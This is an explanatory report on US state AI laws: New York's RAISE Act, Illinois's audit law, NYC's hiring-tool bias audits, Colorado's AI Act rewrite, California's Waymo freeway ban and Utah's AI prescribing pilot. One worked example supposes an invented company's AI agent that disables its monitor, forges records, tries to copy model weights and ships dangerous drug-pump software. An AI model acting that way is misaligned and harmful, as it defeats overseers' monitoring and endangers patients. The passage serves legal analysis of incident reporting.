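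Large developers must also register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They give their addresses, contacts and main owners, and renew the registration every two years or when something important changes. Failing to register can cost $1,000 a day. Unlike a licence, registration does not require the office to judge a model safe before the company can offer it.

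For other violations, including reporting an incident late or breaking a commitment in a framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines apply only to large developers.

New York started preparing late. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened registration on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office has broad formal powers, but it will have had little time to build expertise before the first incident reports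 arrive.

### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but two of its main duties, publishing a safety framework and hiring an auditor, begin on 1 January 2028. The delay matters little for frameworks, since California already requires them, but it gives auditors time to prepare. From 2027 developers must publish reports on new models, report incidents within 72 hours and respect whistleblower protections like California's. Large developers must also register every year and pay a share of the administrative costs.

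Illinois's law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, allows a company to hire any outside auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. It does not create a licence or register for auditors. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

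The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Because those rules require a company to follow its own framework, the auditor must find out whether the company ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised. The audit does not directly cover the sections on reporting incidents to the state or on whistleblowers.

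The auditor's report must say whether the company substantially complied, explain any important failures and recommend improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the evidence and any conflicts of interest, and name everyone who worked on the audit.

Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may require them to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company can still redact it.

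The Illinois audit requirement goes well beyond California's law, under which nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it keeps its promises. But an audit does not establish that a model is safe. Suppose a company's framework promises to test a model once a year for its ability to help make biological weapons. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, but the company can pass the audit even if more frequent tests would have been wiser. The auditor does not have to test the model.

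Finding good auditors may also be difficult. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which AI auditing still largely lacks. California's two new auditor laws could help, because Illinois companies could choose auditors from California's register even though Illinois does not require it. The company still picks its auditor and can choose a different one the next year, so auditors have some incentive to please it despite the ban on paying for a good result.

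### The three laws side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
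| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Special whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
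| Who can sue for these fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The three states also define a critical safety incident in the same way, so New York and Illinois copied the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in SB 53. Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act in March, and Pritzker signed SB 315 fifteen days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. A 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that a company has to report. New York's office might be able to close part of the gap by rule, though a company could argue that only the legislature can widen the definition.

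### One incident under three laws

Suppose that in March 2027 Larkspur, an invented company with revenue above $500 million, offers its models in all three states and uses an AI agent to write the company's software. The agent starts to hide what it is doing.

| Time | What happens | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 (hour 0) | The agent's activity records stop arriving. Engineers suspect an ordinary fault. | None yet |
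| Tuesday 05:00 (hour 20) | Engineers find that the agent switched off its monitor, forged records to hide this and tried to copy the model's weights. | New York and Illinois: Friday 05:00 (hour 92). California: 15 days from discovery |
| Tuesday 15:00 (hour 30) | They find that it also sent a hospital faulty software for its drug pumps, which could kill a patient. | All three: warn an appropriate authority by Wednesday 15:00 (hour 54) |
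| Wednesday 21:00 (hour 60) | Larkspur's safety committee formally determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. | New York's other trigger would give Saturday 21:00 (hour 132) |
| Thursday 17:00 (hour 80) | Larkspur sends its incident report to all three states. | On time everywhere |

The incident probably qualifies under the rule on deception. The agent forged records to defeat Larkspur's monitoring, did so during real work, and tried to take the weights, which suggests a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the engineers had found only that the monitor was off, Larkspur might reasonably have decided that no state required a report.

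Larkspur can meet every deadline by following the strictest one. It should call the hospital immediately, whatever the law says, and it has until Wednesday afternoon to warn a suitable public authority. One warning may be enough for all three states, because none of them requires the warning to go to its own officials. The ordinary reports also need the same basic facts: when the incident occurred, why it qualifies, what happened and whether it involved internal use. Larkspur can write one account on Thursday and correct it later if it learns more.

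A developer must report the incident to California's emergency services office, New York's DIGIT, the Illinois emergency management agency and the Illinois attorney general. Reporting only to the state with the shortest deadline is not enough, because none of the laws treats a report to another state as a substitute.

Larkspur could also miss a deadline by assuming that the 72 hours start at the same time in New York and Illinois. New York's law puts "or" between its two triggers, so Larkspur might argue that it can count from its formal determination on Wednesday. If it relied on that argument and reported on Saturday evening, it would be 40 hours late in Illinois, where reasonable belief is the only trigger. The safe course is to count from the earliest trigger everywhere.

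These complications are real, but Larkspur can still comply with all three laws because none of them forbids what another requires.

### Using a federal standard instead

Each law has an interoperability provision, which lets a developer meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes a common procedure.

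First, the state agency accepts a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a standard. The standard's requirements for incident reports must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. California and New York accept a standard by adopting a regulation, while Illinois lists it on the agency's website. The developer then tells the agency that it will use the federal standard. From then on, the developer complies with the corresponding state duty if it meets that standard and violates state law if it doesn't.

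Suppose CAISI issued voluntary guidance asking developers to report incidents within 48 hours. New York could accept the guidance because it is stricter than the state's own 72-hour deadline. If Larkspur then chose to use the guidance but reported an incident after 60 hours, it would break New York law, even though it had met the 72-hour deadline. A state can therefore make voluntary federal guidance enforceable, but only against companies that have chosen to use it.

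If Congress required reports within ten days, California could accept that standard in place of its 15 days, but New York and Illinois would have little basis for treating ten days as equivalent to their 72 hours. Larkspur could use the federal deadline in California but would still have to report to the other two states within 72 hours.

New York also requires a developer that uses a federal standard to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. AGORA's copy of California's law, *California SB 53* (2025), contains no such requirement, so California's officials might have to get the report from the federal government.

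California and New York let a federal standard replace only their incident reporting rules. Developers there would still have to publish the safety frameworks and model reports that state law requires, however good the federal rules were. Illinois also lets a federal standard replace its framework and audit requirements, which could save a company much more work.

Illinois offers developers the most relief, but it sets stricter conditions for the federal standard. The standard must require equivalent incident reporting and address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. It must also require independent audits, Illinois's most distinctive requirement, that are at least as strict as the state's and cover both incident reporting and risk assessments. The 48-hour guidance would therefore not qualify in Illinois unless it also required such audits or officials could combine it with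 another federal document that did.

Morrison Foerster argue that these provisions make courts less likely to find that a future federal law impliedly preempts the state laws. That is plausible if the federal rule is at least as strict, because a developer could satisfy both governments by following one rule. It is much less plausible if Congress chooses a weaker rule, such as a thirty-day deadline, which would not qualify in any of the three states. An interoperability provision also cannot protect a state law that Congress expressly overrides.

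### How much of a patchwork is it?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Illinois law makes state AI regulation more fragmented or more uniform. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it adds to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) instead sees a "common state-level regulatory model" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

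The California, New York and Illinois laws cover the same models and the same large developers, define catastrophic risk in the same way and require frameworks on the same ten subjects. They even share a minor rule that a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Dunne (2026) suggests that the states coordinated, with California contributing transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. The shared wording is strong evidence of deliberate copying, but Illinois could have copied the other two laws without any joint plan.

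Most of the differences between the state laws add work for companies but don't create conflicting requirements. A developer can write one framework detailed enough for New York and publish it everywhere. It can put its risk summaries in the machine-readable format that only Illinois requires, and California and New York will still accept them. The Illinois audit report will be public, so officials in New York and California can read it without requiring an audit themselves. A company will still have to register twice, pay two sets of fees and send incident reports to several offices.

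For a company with revenue above $500 million, this is a manageable nuisance. The audit will probably be the largest new expense, and it would cost money under a single national law too. Many of the same companies also have to follow the European Union's rules, which METR (2026) summarise alongside the three state laws. Few start-ups can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the usual complaint that fifty sets of rules would crush start-ups is a weak objection to these laws.

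*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives more weight to the differences and calls some of New York's provisions "a marked departure" from California's. The best reason to take these differences seriously is the office's power to make rules, because New York could start with nearly the same duties as California and then add its own reports, forms and definitions. Three attorneys general could also interpret the same words differently, and a company would not know which reading was right until a court decided.

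States could also move away from the common model as they strengthen their laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of consensus on published safety frameworks in these laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But California's November proposals would replace companies' own standards with a state minimum and cut the deadline for incident reports to 48 hours. Hochul has also said New York could require a "kill switch", according to Spangler.

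Companies could easily comply with a 48-hour deadline by following it everywhere. Different technical standards would be harder to meet, because a developer might have to test every model twice before release if California and New York required different testing methods. If California ordered a company to shut a model down entirely, people in New York and Illinois would lose it too, whatever their own officials thought of the danger.

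States could reduce some of the duplication themselves. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports with other states. New York's law already lets its office pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental bodies. Companies would still have to file separately unless the states changed their laws, but a small office in one state could learn from reports and expertise in another.

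## New York City and Colorado: early rules on automated decisions

The state laws on frontier models cover a few rich companies and disasters that have mostly not happened. New York City and Colorado acted earlier, to regulate software that employers, lenders and landlords already used to make decisions about people. In 2021 New York City's council passed a narrow law on hiring tools, which the city has struggled to enforce. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect.

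### What the New York City law requires

Large employers often use software to sort job applications, for example by ranking CVs or scoring recorded interviews. Software that learned from past hiring decisions may repeat their biases. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have such tools checked for bias and to tell applicants about them. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023, after two rounds of public comment on draft rules.

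New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its rules apply to tools that produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. They do not apply to decisions about pay or dismissal, or to software that only transcribes or translates. They can cover a tool that screens applicants early in the process, even if a person makes the final choice.

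The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies to a firm that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and past experience 30% each. It does not apply to a firm that uses the same tool but gives the score and the interview 40% each, unless that firm lets the score overrule the interviewer.

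An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Employers that use the same vendor's tool can share an audit, but they must contribute their own data if they have any.

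Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and say which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice must let applicants request an alternative process or an accommodation. Employers can refuse unless another law, such as one protecting disabled people, requires them to agree, though the law firm DLA Piper describes this as a right to "opt out".

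The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, as is each failure to give notice. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a city agency that mostly polices unfair business practices, enforces the law.

### How the impact ratio works

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool passes to the next stage. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the impact ratio. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

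American regulators have long used a ratio of 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests that a hiring practice may be discriminatory but does not prove it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.4 could keep using the tool without breaking it, though rejected applicants might sue under other discrimination laws.

The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. This invented example, with only two racial groups, shows why the combinations matter.

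| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 50 | 30 | 60% | 1.00 |
| White women | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 50 | 30 | 60% | 1.00 |

The tool passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, so the ratio by sex is 1. The ratio by race is also 1. White women and Black men pass much less often than the other groups, but this is visible only when sex and race are combined.

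Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the city's own worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. That prevents some misleading results, but auditors may then never check how a tool treats the smallest minorities.

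Some tools give each applicant a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss an imbalance among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those ten.

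### Few employers published audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices on employers' websites, as a job seeker might. The students checked 391 employers and spent up to half an hour on each. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), 18 employers had published an audit, 13 had published a notice, and 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

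The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided the rules did not cover theirs. Employers could also email the notice to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no duty to publish one. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

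The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. The study also took place only a few months after enforcement began, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. The study is good evidence that applicants could rarely find the information the law was meant to give them, but it cannot show how many employers broke the law.

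Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers may have published mainly the good results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

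An employer with a poor result has a good reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio would help the plaintiffs. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but this explanation fits the auditors' accounts better than the idea that nearly every tool was fair.

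Local Law 144 changed some employers' behaviour. One told the researchers it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others also avoided them, even though the city was not enforcing the law. This would have helped applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the software were fairer, and the law does not require employers to audit recruiters.

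### Weak enforcement and a new commissioner

DCWP was poorly prepared to enforce the law. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. She added that it had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who never received a notice may not know that software contributed to their rejection.

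The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's first two years of enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and rechecked 32 companies' published bias audits, which DCWP had already examined. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem in the bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones.

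Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, give more detail, though their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. One test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data they used, and how companies had published the results. All 32 companies had published something, so the review could not show how many others had ignored the law.

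DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints properly, check whether companies renewed their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office, whose experts it had rarely used. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. That was probably the most important recommendation, because violations are hard for applicants to notice.

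Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine as commissioner of DCWP. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says that the mayor has given DCWP a larger budget and more staff, and that a new research division will help it with complicated investigations. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

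DCWP is therefore much better equipped to enforce Local Law 144 than it was in 2023, but its attention is still divided, because it also has to police hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. More investigators also cannot close the gap in the law's coverage, since an employer can avoid the law by giving the tool's score slightly less weight. DCWP could reduce this gap without a new law from the council, because it wrote the narrow definition itself.

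Other states have since regulated hiring software differently. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that draws on Local Law 144 but requires only notices, not bias audits. It is due to apply to hiring tools from October 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whereas a New York City employer can comply with Local Law 144 by publishing its audit results, even if they are bad.

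### How a state can override its cities

State law can override a city's rules, expressly or by implication, much as federal law can override a state's. Cities are more vulnerable than states because the US Constitution reserves powers to the states and does not mention cities.

A city's protection therefore depends mainly on its own state, and New York's constitution gives cities some. The legislature generally may not single out one city's local affairs unless that city asks it to, though courts allow exceptions for matters that concern the whole state. The legislature can also pass laws that apply to all cities, so it could replace Local Law 144 with a statewide law on hiring tools.

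California's SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models, but it does not stop a Californian city from regulating hiring software.

Cities also find it harder to regulate the companies that develop the software. New York City can regulate local employers but, as Wright and colleagues note, not developers based elsewhere. Most employers rent their tools from these developers, who hold the training data and technical details that an auditor may need. Colorado tried to regulate both employers and developers.

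### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make important decisions about people or play a substantial part in making them. The law firm Alston & Bird lists education, employment, financial services, healthcare, housing and insurance among the areas covered. The Act applied to developers and to deployers, the businesses and other organisations that use the systems.

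Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this as AI use that results in unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. A company might break this duty by ignoring clear warning signs, but it would not break it merely because its system discriminated despite sensible precautions.

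"Reasonable care" is a flexible standard, so companies could not be sure how a court would apply it to AI. The Act reduced this uncertainty by listing specific steps. If a company took them, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the state attorney general proved otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Developers had to give deployers information about a system's risks and limits. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people when they used it for an important decision. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision would get an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data, and a chance to appeal, with the appeal reviewed by a person where feasible.

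Under the Act, for example, a landlord who used software to screen tenants would have had to check whether it unfairly rejected disabled people, using information from the software's developer. A rejected applicant could have learned the reason and asked for a human review. The Act exempted the smallest deployers from some of these duties.

### Postponement and a lawsuit

The Act never had secure political support. Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It was due to take effect in February 2026, which gave the legislature almost two years to revise it. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, technology companies objected to the cost, and many in the industry warned that businesses would avoid Colorado. Consumer advocates wanted to keep the protections. After attempts to agree on amendments failed in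 2025, the legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged the Act in federal court. Accounts differ on what then kept the state from enforcing it, though both may be true. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, says the court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. Such an order preserves the situation while a case continues and does not decide whether a law is valid. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* says the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the Act that summer, while its replacement was waiting to take effect.

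President Trump also criticised the Act by name in his December 2025 order on state AI laws, which created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026, two months after the Act's repeal, a federal proposal again singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

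### The 2026 replacement

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old Act was due to take effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and covers automated technology that uses personal data and "materially influences" important decisions about people. The table compares the two laws, based on Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) and Alston & Bird.

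| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No such duty, but ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Telling people about the technology | Required | Required |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, and an appeal | Explanation, correction of data, and human review |
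| Small businesses that use the technology | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |
| Start date | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

The new law is weaker in most respects but still covers a wide range of decisions. Morrison Foerster (2026) call it a "lighter-touch" regime that retains "broad applicability". It is stricter in one respect, because small businesses will have to follow it too.

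The remaining protections mainly help individuals. A woman whose loan application fails because the lender's system has her income wrong can find the error, correct it and ask a person to look again. But if the system rejects women more often than men with similar finances, she is unlikely to discover this without comparing results for many applicants. Impact assessments would have required lenders to look for such patterns, and New York City's bias audits do so for hiring. Colorado's new law requires an explanation for applicants, which New York City does not, but it doesn't require anyone to calculate an impact ratio.

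xAI's lawsuit might still delay the start of the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was continuing in October, when the attorney general was due to hold a hearing on detailed rules for the law.

### Was Colorado too early?

Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, said of the first that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News (2026). The federal pressure and the lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but they do not explain why it wanted to change the Act, because lawmakers had been trying to revise it since 2024, before Trump's order or xAI's suit. Goodwin also credits a bipartisan committee with recommending the changes that became the new law. More likely, the legislature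 wanted to change the Act because it had passed a broad law before settling who should pay for it and how much checking was reasonable.

The long delay before the Act's start date let the legislature reconsider before companies had to follow the rules, although those that prepared early wasted some of their effort. But it also meant that nobody learned whether the Act would have worked, so opponents could not show what the impact assessments actually cost, nor supporters that they reduced discrimination.

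New York City's law was much narrower than Colorado's and had serious faults, but it was in force long enough for researchers and state auditors to identify them. The city can now fix its complaints system, look for violations itself and tighten its definition of a covered tool. Colorado might have obtained similar evidence by starting with one kind of decision, such as hiring or lending, and extending the law once it knew the cost and results of the assessments.

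## State permits for AI products: driverless cars in California and prescribing in Utah

New York City and Colorado passed laws to regulate automated decisions. California and Utah have controlled particular AI products through permits, without a law on AI models. A permit gives officials more control than a disclosure law, because the company needs permission to operate and the agency can attach conditions. In October 2026, Utah let an AI system prescribe acne treatments. A month later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

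### Who regulates a driverless car

Two Californian agencies share authority over driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether, where and in what conditions a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for money, decides whether a company may offer rides. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, needs permission from both. When the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, the company still needed the CPUC's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the CPUC approved a passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already approved.

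The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, sets standards for vehicles and oversees recalls, while states license drivers. Driverless software blurs this division because it is both part of the car and its driver.

California's rules build on the federal ones. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must certify that its cars meet federal standards or show that NHTSA has exempted them. It must give the DMV any federal defect report on the day it files the report. It must also send the DMV the crash reports that NHTSA requires, and keep sending them even if NHTSA cancels the requirement.

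Cities have much less power. A company must tell local authorities where and when its cars will operate, but does not need their consent. Local emergency officials can bar driverless cars from an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

### How a company gets a permit

The California DMV adopted its current rules in April 2026. A company must first test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. For ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies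 with permits to test with a driver, but only six with permits to test without one.

The DMV grants the final permit if it judges that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define this term. The two testing stages can reveal common faults but not rare ones. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 80 million miles, so 100,000 miles without a death is almost no evidence that a car is safer than a human driver. Safety therefore depends heavily on what the DMV can do once the cars are in service.

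The April rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, hours, locations or types of road, and require a person in the car. These measures are much more targeted than full suspension, which the DMV used in 2023 against Cruise, a rival of Waymo, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian. That suspension stopped all of the company's driverless operations in the state. A regulator that could only impose a full suspension might hesitate to act on a fault that affects one kind of road.

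### The Waymo order

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The public learned of the order six days later.

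Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident, but Waymo had supposedly fixed the problem already. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the history. In April the company reviewed six events in Phoenix in which its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, or had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

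Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The recall was a software update that helped the cars recognise construction zones and slow down in them. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, according to its report to NHTSA, though *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) says late July.

The November incidents showed that the update had not fully worked. A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that "recurring incursions" into construction zones, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents, posed an imminent hazard to the public. The repeated incursions justified a quick order even without a crash, because a car that enters a closed lane at speed could hit people working there.

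The April rules also use "imminent hazard" as the test for an immediate restriction, which the DMV can impose without the usual 30 days' notice. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or a DMV employee conducts the hearing, so this first review is not independent. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to deal with.

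Waymo went further than the order required by also pausing driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept its service on city streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week. It also planned to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

Waymo has often defended its cars with crash statistics, calculating that they have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that injure someone than human drivers do. If these figures are right, a complete ban could cause more injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. But an average over all roads can hide a weakness in one situation, and the Route 101 incident did not affect the crash figures because the cars hit nothing. The DMV's order addressed both problems by stopping only freeway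 driving, where the fault had recurred.

In mid-November the DMV had given no timetable for deciding whether freeway driving could resume.

### Utah's power to relax its rules

In Utah a permit can allow something that state law would otherwise prohibit. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and put it in charge of an "AI learning laboratory". A company can ask the office for "regulatory mitigation", which relaxes particular state rules for a limited trial. The office consults the agency that normally enforces those rules, then negotiates an agreement with the company.

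States allow only licensed people, such as doctors, to prescribe medicine, so professional licensing is the obstacle for a company that wants an AI system to do it. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing therefore joined the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in its agreement with Nolla Health, the company behind the acne pilot (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

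The agreement lasts twelve months from the launch and covers only the services in Nolla's approved proposal. Nolla may not sell patients' data or suggest that Utah endorses its product. Laws that the agreement does not waive still apply, and patients who suffer physical harm can sue under them. Nolla's terms of service may not limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs, because patients would bear most of the risk if the trial both relaxed the rules and let the company avoid liability.

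### AI prescriptions for acne

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026. The company describes it as the first American programme in which AI issues initial prescriptions. The AI assesses a patient's symptoms and can prescribe from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. It cannot prescribe tablets such as isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Prices start at $4.99 a month.

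*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of decreasing human supervision. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

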